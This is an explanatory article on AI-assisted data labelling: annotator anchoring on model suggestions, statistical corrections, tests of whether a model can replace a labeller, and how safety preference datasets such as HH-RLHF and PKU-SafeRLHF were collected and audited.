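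SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". A checker has to decide whether each outline is good and fits the phrase, and whether the model has outlined every matching object. Without the second check, someone could approve three perfect outlines in a picture of four striped cats. People did both checks at first. Meta then trained AI verifiers on their answers, which roughly doubled the rate of annotation and left people more time for difficult images and missing objects. The verifiers learned much of how people judge outlines, including any mistakes that people made consistently.

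### Captions for robot videos

Robot recordings need labels that divide a task into short steps, like those that Physical Intelligence used for π0.7. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) presents a program that writes such labels automatically for LeRobot, the company's open-source robotics library. It works in two passes:

1. A model of images and text receives frames taken every half second, with the time printed on each one. It describes only what is visible.
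2. The model receives its own description and splits the recording into steps. A new step starts when, for example, the robot grasps or releases an object, or a lid opens.

For a recording of someone making tea, the output might be "pick up the kettle" from 6.2 to 13.0 seconds and "place the kettle on the front burner" from 13.0 to 21.4 seconds. Labelling 100 30-second recordings costs about $1.20 in computing.

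The quality is still modest. Hugging Face compared the program's output with 743 steps that people had marked in 100 recordings. The program scored 0.197 out of 1 for finding the same steps. When a step matched, its label agreed with the human one 61% of the time. People don't always agree on where a step starts and ends, and Hugging Face doesn't report how one person would score against another, so it is unclear how close to 1 a good annotator would get.

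A person therefore has to check where each step starts and ends, whether the label names the right object and action, and whether a step is missing. The start and end times need the most attention. If the robot has gripped the kettle by 11 seconds but the label doesn't change until 13, a policy trained on the recording gets two seconds of carrying labelled as picking up. Watching all 100 recordings once takes 50 minutes, which costs about $17 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. That is 14 times the cost of the computing, and it doesn't include time for corrections.

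### What 10,000 labels might cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A team needs yes-or-no labels for 10,000 items. A person charges $0.30 to label an item and $0.15 to check a suggested label, and is wrong on 5% of items when labelling alone. A model costs $0.02 per item and is wrong on 10%. Every total includes $600 for the pilot and a final audit.

| Arrangement | Cost | Wrong labels | Where the errors come from |
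|---|---|---|---|
| One person labels everything | $3,600 | 500 | 5% of 10,000 |
| The model proposes and a person verifies | $2,300 | 390 | The checker overlooks 300 of the model's 1,000 errors and spoils 90 correct labels |
| The model keeps 7,000 confident items and people label 3,000 | $1,700 | 450 | 3% of the confident items (210) and 8% of the harder ones (240) |
| A person and the model label independently, and a second person settles 1,100 disputes | $4,130 | 310 | 200 shared errors and 110 disputes settled wrongly |
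| People label 1,000 items and a small model, costing $50 in all, labels 9,000 | $950 | 1,130 | 5% of the human labels (50) and 12% of the model's (1,080) |

Routing by confidence costs $750 more than the cheapest arrangement and removes 680 errors, or about $1.10 per error. Independent labelling costs another $2,430 and removes only 140 more errors, or about $17 per error. The extra expense of independent labelling may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis, but probably not for clickbait.

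The comparison depends heavily on the 3% error rate among items the model is confident about. If the true rate is 8%, routing by confidence leaves 800 wrong labels instead of 450, at the same cost. At that rate, the team should expect to find about 20 errors in an audit of 250 randomly chosen confident items, instead of 7 or 8.

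## Checking labels that a model suggested

The cost estimate for 10,000 labels assumed that a person checking a model's suggestions misses 300 of its 1,000 errors, but few teams know how many errors their own checkers miss. People often accept a suggested label because it looks plausible, so a dataset may largely reflect the model's judgement even if a person approved every label.

### How suggestions change labels

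In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The main task was to mark the themes in 200 excerpts from New York group conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines. Workers could apply any number of 20 labels, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

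The baseline group worked without suggestions. Three other groups received labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, each in a different form:

- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags";
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- labels already highlighted in the form.

The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. Each person worked in only one condition.

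In the baseline group, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. In the groups that saw its suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form already highlighted those labels.

Changes this large can alter what a study finds. The label "basing decisions on data" was assigned to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's list. An analyst using the list would therefore conclude that this was a fairly common reason for getting vaccinated rather than a rare one.

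People who saw suggestions generally reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. But failure rates on test questions with a widely agreed answer did not differ significantly between groups. Across all conditions, people failed 11.6% of these questions.

The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's, but not that they got worse. Someone choosing from 20 labels will probably miss a few that apply, so a suggestion can be a useful reminder. And the baseline was only a majority vote among non-experts who often disagreed. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to influence.

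Anchoring also affects more factual work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that a model had filled in. Those who liked AI left more errors uncorrected than sceptics, who sometimes changed correct values but were more accurate overall. The accuracy of the model's first three tables had no effect on how people handled the next seven, so a few obvious errors at the start may not make checkers more careful.

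### When checking saves time

Schroeder and colleagues had expected suggestions to make people faster, but they didn't.

| Conversations | Suggestions | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
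| Boston | GPT-4, list | 84.4 |

The people who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra time.

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, found the opposite in a much smaller check. Two annotators reviewed a model's labels for 40 Polish texts, with 24 yes-or-no labels per text for emotions and tone. This took them about a third less time than labelling without the model's answers. Agreement between the annotators, and between each annotator and the model, was 70 to 80% with suggestions and slightly lower without. The researchers therefore had them check the model's labels on another 160 texts. But the test was too small to rule out a substantial anchoring effect, and some of the agreement may have come from both annotators seeing the same suggestions.

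The difference in speed probably has several causes. Langner and colleagues' annotators made 24 decisions per text and only had to change the labels they disagreed with. Most of Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers had to read a list and then enter their choices themselves. Highlighted labels removed that step and took less time than lists.

Suggestions also can't reduce the time annotators spend reading. The conversation excerpts averaged 592 characters, or about 100 words, which take roughly 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, almost half the baseline time in New York. Meta's annotators saved far more time on outlines because an outline takes much longer to draw than to check. A team can therefore expect to save time if producing the label takes much longer than understanding the item.

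### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues also used the labels to calculate F1 scores for the models. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the baseline labels, but each scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. On one label, "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The models' answers were the same in both evaluations, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels.

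Evaluating a model against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions is circular. Suppose people working alone would agree with a model on 70 of 100 items. When they see its suggestions, they also accept 20 of the 30 they would otherwise have rejected. The model's score rises from 70% to 90%, although the model hasn't improved. If a competing model gives the answers people would have chosen on their own for those 20 items, those answers are marked wrong and its score drops by 20 points.

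Annotators who see the same model suggestion tend to agree with one another, which raises Cohen's kappa, the usual check on label quality, even if the suggestion is wrong. An evaluation therefore needs at least some labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

### Three ways to reduce or measure anchoring

One remedy is to show annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo did this when labelling sentences by who might say them, for example an adult or a vegetarian. After the annotators had made their judgements, a senior expert reviewed some of their disagreements with the model and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

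This takes a full human label for every item, so the model doesn't save the annotator any time, but it can help catch oversights. Gao and colleagues compared Duolingo's older human labels with the revised ones. For eight of the nine attributes, over 90% of the sentences people had marked were marked correctly, but people had often marked only about half the sentences they should have. Oversights are probably less common in everyday work, because the researchers chose many sentences because the model disagreed with the old labels, and they had also refined the definitions.

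Gao and colleagues didn't compare this order with showing the suggestion first. The model may also have influenced the annotators indirectly, since a language model had helped identify patterns for the labelling guidelines, which experts then edited.

Another option is to show two conflicting answers, as Yi did with the French medical directories. The person has to choose between them, so she can't just approve a default. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring but didn't measure the effect. The method can't help with items on which the models agree, and the person may assume that one of the two answers must be right.

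The option that takes the least work is a blind sample. Software hides the suggestions for a random selection of items, perhaps 5%, and people label these without them. This shows how strong the anchoring effect is, though it doesn't prevent anchoring on the rest. If people agree with the model on 90% of the items with suggestions and 75% of the blind ones, the suggestions account for about 15 percentage points of the agreement.

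The sample has to be random. A sample of the items the model was least confident about would make the model look worse than it is and miss its confident errors.

### Correcting a total with a blind sample

A blind sample can also correct a total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many model labels with a few human ones to estimate quantities such as averages, along with a valid margin of error. The method makes no assumptions about how the model works. For an average, the formula is

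corrected estimate = model's average on all items + (human average − model's average on the sample).

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 comments as toxic. On a random sample of 500, people mark 25% and the model marks 31%. The model's rate is 6 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the comments is 30 − 6 = 24%.

The people's 25% is already an unbiased estimate, so the benefit of including the model is a smaller margin of error. How much smaller depends on how often the model and the people disagree on single comments. Suppose the model wrongly flags 40 of the 500 comments and misses 10, which gives the same difference of 6 points. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

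(0.10 − 0.06²) / 500 + (0.30 × 0.70) / 10,000 = 0.00021,

where 0.10 is the share of comments on which they disagree. The square root is about 0.015, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 2.9 points either way. The human labels alone would give a margin of 3.8 points, and people would have to label almost 900 comments to bring it down to 2.9.

If the model wrongly flagged 65 comments and missed 35, the difference would still be 6 points, but the margin would grow to 4.0. Using the model would then be slightly worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version of the method that avoids this by adapting to the quality of the model's labels.

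In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the basic method requires that the sample and the remaining items be random draws from the same source, and that the model be independent of the data used for the correction. A team that has used the 500 human labels to train the model or improve its instructions therefore needs a new sample.

The correction applies only to the total. In the first example, the model and the people disagreed on 10% of the sample, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are probably still wrong, and the method doesn't show which ones. A moderation system that acts on individual comments will still make those mistakes.

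Totals for smaller groups need their own corrections. If 50 of the 500 sampled comments are in Spanish, the margin of error for Spanish will be about three times as wide as for the full sample.

A sample is also blind only if the people labelling it work without a model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystrokes and software that recognises model-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% of crowdworkers used language models when paid to summarise abstracts. A chatbot is more tempting for a writing task like this than for ticking boxes, and the figure may have changed since 2023. But covert use would weaken the correction. If a random third of the 500 human labels were copied from the same model, the measured difference would be about 4 points instead of 6, and the corrected estimate would be 26% instead of 24%.

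### Testing whether a model can replace a labeller

A team may want to know whether it can use the model in place of another annotator. A high score against the majority label doesn't settle this, because individual people also disagree with the majority.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each person in turn. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test then works as follows:

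1. Leave out one annotator and, for each item, compare her label and the model's with the labels of the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches those people at least as well as she does, and the share on which she matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from her share, because a model's labels are cheaper. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
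4. The model wins against her if its share is significantly higher than her reduced share.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose there are 100 items. The model matches the other annotators better on 10, the annotator does so on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.85 and hers is 0.90, so she leads by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. If she is an expert, her lead is three standard errors below the allowance of 0.2, and the model wins. If she is a crowdworker, her lead is only one standard error below the allowance of 0.1, which isn't enough evidence. A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, because the allowance accounts for its lower price.

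Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of instructions. Within a single dataset of skin lesion photographs, all the models they tested passed on colour but had difficulty with shape, such as whether a border was irregular.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and measures how much agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best instructions for each model, this rose to 95. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

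Both tests need human labels made without the model's suggestions, because annotators anchoring on those suggestions will help the model pass. Passing shows only that the model's labels fit in with those of the annotators as a group. They may still differ consistently from the labels of a minority, which matters when people disagree because of their values.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

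Even a model that makes few mistakes can produce a false finding if it makes them more often in one group than in another. Suppose researchers compare 2,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and 20% of each party's sentences are about the economy. The model correctly marks all of these, but it also wrongly marks 5% of the first party's other sentences and 1% of the second party's. It therefore marks 24% of the first party's sentences and 20.8% of the second's as being about the economy. Although 97.6% of its labels are correct, the difference between the parties is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. Using the model to label more sentences would make the false finding look more certain.

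In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested how often this kind of problem leads to wrong conclusions. "Hacking" here means the choice of model and instructions, which can change a study's result by accident or on purpose. They had 18 models label data for 37 social science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

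The risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from a model's labels was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for random labels. Each figure is the average of two error rates. For GPT-4o, one of the best models, the labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%.

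Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a result just under the 5% threshold can cross it after a few labels change. The risk was highest for such borderline results but stayed substantial for clearer ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but higher accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct conclusions either, nor did high agreement between the human annotators.

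For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant one, so a researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to their models and instructions in advance and report every combination they try.

Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings fell to around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels raised it to 30–38%. Corrections based on the same idea as prediction-powered inference could lower it to about 5%, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used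 model labels. When researchers had very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk.

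## Collecting safety preferences

A toxicity label describes a single comment. To make a chatbot safer, developers also ask people to compare two answers to the same request and pick the safer one. Even a correct comparison can mislead developers who train on it, because the safer answer may still be dangerous.

Safety preferences were collected very differently for two public datasets. HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless", comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the assistant that Anthropic trained on it. PKU-SafeRLHF comes from a group at Peking University that had already released the BeaverTails dataset and the Safe RLHF training method. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents 265,000 question-answer pairs, each with a safety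 label, and 166,800 comparisons between two answers.

### Prompts and answers

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and worked on helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. For harmlessness, they had to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, each worker then saw two of the model's answers and picked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task.

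At Peking University, language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. People prepared safety guidelines and 30 example prompts for each of 19 categories of harm. A model then used these to write three new prompts that broke the guidelines, ranging from mild to severe. Another step added a motive. For example, a question about secretly discharging industrial wastewater into a river became a request from someone whose factory pays high treatment fees.

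Having a model follow a template covers every category with little effort, but the resulting prompts aren't aimed at the weaknesses of a particular chatbot. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with prompts from existing datasets. After one round of training, their chatbot handled most of the safety prompts well, so the researchers began attacking it themselves to find prompts it still handled badly.

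The two answers also have to differ, or labellers have nothing to compare. Ji and colleagues generated one answer and ten alternatives, kept the three alternatives least similar to it, discarded any garbled text and randomly picked one of those that remained. Dai and colleagues chose the model Alpaca-7B partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. If it always refused, labellers would have had little to choose between. Because it has so few safeguards, however, both answers in a pair are often harmful.

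Anthropic updated its models about once a week with fresh comparisons, which helped keep the labels up to date.

### What the labeller has to decide

Anthropic largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what helpfulness and harmfulness meant, according to a passage from the company quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). The company hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with more checking.

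PKU-SafeRLHF breaks the judgement into parts:

- whether each answer is safe, given the question;
- which of the 19 categories of harm an unsafe answer falls into;
- how severe the harm is;
- which of the two answers is more harmful;
- which of the two is more helpful, leaving harm aside.

Another label records one overall preference for the same pair. Severity has three levels. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs professionals or the authorities, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

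People and an AI model jointly labelled safety, category and severity, whereas Ji and colleagues describe the overall comparisons as human preferences. They report that the joint process made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. If people saw the model's labels before giving their own, anchoring could explain some of that consistency, so these safety labels can't be assumed to be independent human judgements.

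Annotators also disagreed at times about the right category for an answer, and economic crime and white-collar crime often both applied. This may matter little for training a chatbot, because an answer in any of the categories is unsafe. It matters more to a company that wants to block one kind of content and allow another.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness need separate questions

Suppose one answer explains in detail how to hide the discharge of wastewater and the other refuses. A labeller asked for the better answer has to weigh usefulness against harm. Two labellers who understand both answers may still choose differently because they differ in how much harm they will accept for a given amount of help, and their labels don't record how much each would accept.

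Dai and colleagues compared separate and overall judgements on answers from their first round. When labellers judged the criteria separately, they agreed with one another on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. When they gave a single overall judgement, they agreed on 61.7%. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23, so separating the criteria helped but left a lot of disagreement. These averages also don't show whether particular groups of people disagree about safety, which raises the question of whose judgement should count.

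The crowdworkers had difficulty ranking a dangerous answer as the more helpful one, or at least with the idea of judging helpfulness and safety separately, and the researchers wrote two guides with examples to explain it. There is some evidence that labellers can separate the two. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness had no significant correlation with the safety labels.

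When labellers give a single overall judgement, each one decides how to trade help against harm. If they rank help and harm separately instead, the developers decide on the trade-off later, during training.

### Reviewing a batch

About 200 people applied through a data company to label data for the Safe RLHF project, and 70 passed a test that required them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The company's staff checked each finished batch. The researchers then reviewed a sample of at least 10% and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to approve a rejection.

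A sample of 50 labels is small for deciding whether to pass a batch. If the researchers would agree with 85% of the labels in a batch of 500, they would still find at least 45 acceptable labels in a random sample of 50 about a fifth of the time, and so pass a batch that falls short. Checking 200 labels would cut the chance of this error to less than 1%.

Dai and colleagues didn't aim for complete agreement, partly because of the cost and because it could introduce more of their own biases. When they tried overall judgements, the average share of labels they approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%. This suggests the researchers and the labellers also made the trade-off differently.

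### When both answers are unsafe

In the earlier wastewater example, one answer is vague and only suggests doing it at night, while the other gives a detailed plan for deceiving inspectors. Both are unsafe, but the vague one is less so. If labellers judge the answers this way, the datasets would contain the following information.

| Question | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Is either answer safe? | No label | Both unsafe |
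| What kind of harm is it? | No label | Environmental damage |
| How severe is it? | No label | Moderate |
| Which answer is less harmful? | The vague one, if the request came up in a harmlessness conversation | The vague one |
| Which answer is more helpful? | The detailed one, if it came up in a helpfulness conversation | The detailed one |

A reward model trained on the HH-RLHF harmlessness label learns to score the vague answer higher. It might score the two answers 5 and 4, or −5 and −6, because only the difference between the scores affects its penalty. This pair doesn't show that a refusal would have been better than either answer, so the reward model can learn that only from other pairs in which a refusal was preferred.

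The Safe RLHF method uses the extra labels to fix a zero point. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way, and a separate cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. A higher cost means a more harmful answer. For each pair, the cost model's training penalty is

−log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more × C_more) − log σ(s_less × C_less),

where σ is the logistic function, C_more and C_less are the costs of the more and less harmful answers, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

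The first term rewards the correct order. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if each pair also included an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

Suppose the cost model gives the detailed answer a cost of 2 and the vague one a cost of 1. The three terms of the penalty are then about 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, or 0.75 in total. If it gave them costs of 0 and −1, the order and the gap would be the same, but the penalty would rise to about 2.32 because the labels mark both answers as unsafe. The cost model therefore learns which answer is safer from the comparison, and that both are unsafe from the labels.

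In the first round, the sign of the cost model's score correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and its scores ranked 74% of test pairs the same way people had. In later rounds, with new prompts and answers, it classified about 85% of answers correctly.

### Training with a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues wanted the chatbot to earn the highest possible reward while every answer stayed at a cost of zero or below. Guaranteeing this for every possible answer is very hard, so they limited the average instead:

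maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0.

J_R is the average reward of the chatbot's answers. J_C is their average cost plus a constant d that the researchers choose. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower, so a larger d makes the limit stricter.

To train with this limit, they turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight, a standard technique called the Lagrangian method:

minimise over the chatbot's weights, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λ × J_C.

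The term −J_R falls as answers become more helpful, so minimising it improves helpfulness. The term λ × J_C adds a penalty, weighted by λ, when the answers are too harmful on average. The maximisation raises λ while J_C is above zero, because a larger λ then makes the whole expression larger. Once the chatbot is within the limit, λ goes down and helpfulness counts for more. The method also keeps the usual penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

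The rule for updating λ is

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × J_C,

where α controls the speed. In the first round, α was 0.01 and λ started at 1. If J_C were 2, one update would raise λ by about 2%.

Suppose a refusal of the wastewater request has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how λ changes which answer training favours.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost, with λ = 0.1 | With λ = 1 |
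|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Vague suggestion | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0.3 | 3 |

At 0.1, training favours the detailed plan. At 1, it favours the refusal by a wide margin. The switch happens at λ = 0.4.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of the chatbot's answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the researchers' own evaluation prompts. People also rated the final version as more helpful than the original. The researchers then compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights, between 0.01 and 100, for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Very high or low weights improved one at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge this comparison, and all the tests used single questions rather than longer conversations.

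Ji and colleagues later trained each of three models once with the overall preference labels and once with the separate ones. Every model did better on both criteria with the separate labels. One model beat its original version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons after training with separate labels and in 88.6% after training with overall ones. However, they used Safe RLHF for the separate labels and ordinary training with a reward model for the overall ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

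A limit on the average can also hide rare but serious failures. If 95 answers have a cost of −4 and 5 have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies the limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to Safe RLHF, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The paper's own method, LARA, balances reward against cost while the chatbot is writing, without changing its weights. The labellers' judgements therefore affect the answers only while the developer keeps LARA switched on.

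### What a 2026 audit found

Many developers use direct preference optimization instead of reward and cost models, and call the two answers in a pair "chosen" and "rejected". For safety training, they want the chosen answer to be safe and the rejected one unsafe. In May 2026, Kumar, Smith and Yadav checked how many pairs in the two datasets meet this condition in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every answer as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

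The chosen answer was unsafe in 82.2% of the 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of the 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF. Only 10,931 of the combined 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%, met the condition.

These numbers make the datasets look almost worthless, and Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted". But their own figures point to a different explanation. Combining the published percentages shows how often each kind of pair occurred, according to GPT-4o-mini:

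| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the pairs in the last row are inverted. In the other rejected pairs, both answers are safe or both are unsafe, and the label may still correctly answer the question the labeller was asked. For example, if both answers about wastewater are unsafe, the label "the vague one is less harmful" is correct. It misleads a developer who takes it to mean "the vague one is safe", because direct preference optimization then makes the vague answer more likely relative to the detailed one and gives the chatbot no example of a refusal.

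HH-RLHF has a different mismatch, because both answers in a helpfulness conversation will often be safe and the worker rejects the less useful one. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether they included the helpfulness conversations. If they did, one would expect a high share of the rejected answers to be safe. In one of their examples, a user asks for a senator's home address, and "Sure, what's your question?" is marked as better than a refusal. That looks like a mistake in a harmlessness conversation but could be reasonable in a helpfulness one.

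Some preference labels seem wrong. In an example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user wants to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen answer offers a muddled suggestion about where to hide it, and the rejected one gives no help. An audit that rates each answer only as safe or unsafe can't measure how often the wrong answer is chosen when both get the same rating.

Buyl and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They had GPT-4o compare the answers in each pair under 21 separate principles, then looked at the pairs where at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other. People had chosen the answer that no principle favoured in 28.9% of these pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Not all of these choices were errors, because the labellers had never seen the list of principles. When GPT-4o picked an overall winner itself, it went against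 the principles less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because the same model had applied them.

The 2026 audit also depends on a model's judgement. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with people on 200 answers from their safety tests, and the two agreed on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model had called an unsafe answer safe. It had labelled 100 of the answers safe, so 13% of those labels were wrong. If the same error rate applied to the datasets, the share of HH-RLHF pairs with a safe rejected answer would drop from 87% to about 76%, and roughly 1,400 chosen answers in the cleaned set would still be unsafe. The researchers didn't test the model on answers from the two datasets, where its error rate may differ.

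PKU-SafeRLHF has a safety label for every answer, so a developer can select pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer without another model. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often those labels matched GPT-4o-mini's. HH-RLHF has no such labels, so someone has to add them by hand or have a model apply written rules.

The audit doesn't show how much harm the discarded pairs do, because the researchers didn't train on the uncleaned data for comparison. They also built a set of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, each with one answer that people had labelled safe and one labelled unsafe. A version of Llama 3 without its safety guardrails still gave harmful answers to 72% of test prompts after training on these pairs with ordinary direct preference optimization, compared with 22% after training on the smaller cleaned set. Kumar and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the difference. The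 small number of prompts may also have contributed, since the BeaverTails pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, about ten pairs per prompt.

### Exposure to harmful material

People who label safety preferences have to read harmful answers, including ones about child abuse, self-harm, sexual violence and terrorism. In red teaming, they also have to think up the harmful requests. Ji and colleagues mostly used models to write the prompts, which removes much of that work but not the reading. If their 28 full-time annotators read all 265,000 answers once, they would read about 9,500 each before comparing any pairs.

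Ji and colleagues report estimated average pay of $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage of $3.69, with eight-hour days and free weekends. Dai and colleagues report similar pay and hours for their project, and regular in-person meet-ups to reduce stress. These accounts date from 2023 and 2024 and come from the researchers who commissioned the work, not from the annotators. Decent pay and regular hours don't reduce how much harmful material annotators read, and Dai and colleagues give no evidence of whether the meet-ups helped.

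A team could reduce labellers' exposure by having a model screen answers first and limiting how many severe ones each person sees in a day. Ji and colleagues trained a model on their labels that could do this screening. In their test, it detected 94% of unsafe answers but rated only 64% of the severe ones as severe, so a daily limit based on its ratings would miss about a third of the severe answers. Removing severe answers from human review altogether would protect labellers better, but the model would then decide alone in the cases where a mistake can do the most damage.

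## Deciding whose judgement of safety counts

When several people judge whether an answer is safe, developers usually combine their judgements into one label before training. If the judgements differ, the rule for combining them determines whose view the model learns.

In an invented example, ten people rate a chatbot's joke about a religious custom. The three who belong to the religion all call the joke unsafe, and six of the other seven call it safe. The majority label is therefore "safe", by six votes to four. A model trained on that label gets no information about the four objections, including the three from members of the religion.

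The same ratings can also support the opposite label:

| How the ratings count | Share calling the joke unsafe | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater equally | 4 of 10, or 40% | Safe |
| Both groups equally | Average of 14% and 100%, or 57% | Unsafe |
| By share of a population with 10% members | 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 100%, or 23% | Safe |

Choosing between these methods means deciding how much influence each group should have, and collecting more ratings won't settle that.

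One joke is also weak evidence that the groups differ. If four of the ten raters object for reasons unrelated to religion, the chance that all three members are among them is 1 in 30. In 1,000 items with the same six-to-four split, this would happen about 33 times by luck. A real difference produces the same pattern across many similar items.

### Error, unclear rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes failures in carrying out the task, ambiguous rules and differences in values. Each requires a different remedy, so a team needs evidence of which one it is dealing with.

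| Cause | Typical evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The rater works implausibly fast, fails easy test items or contradicts herself on repeated ones | Review her work and discard it if necessary |
| Unclear instructions | Disagreements cluster around one rule, and raters' explanations show that they read it differently | Rewrite the rule with examples and collect new labels |
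| Different values | Raters understand the item and the rule in the same way, and give the same answer and a coherent reason when asked again | Keep the judgements and decide how to combine them |

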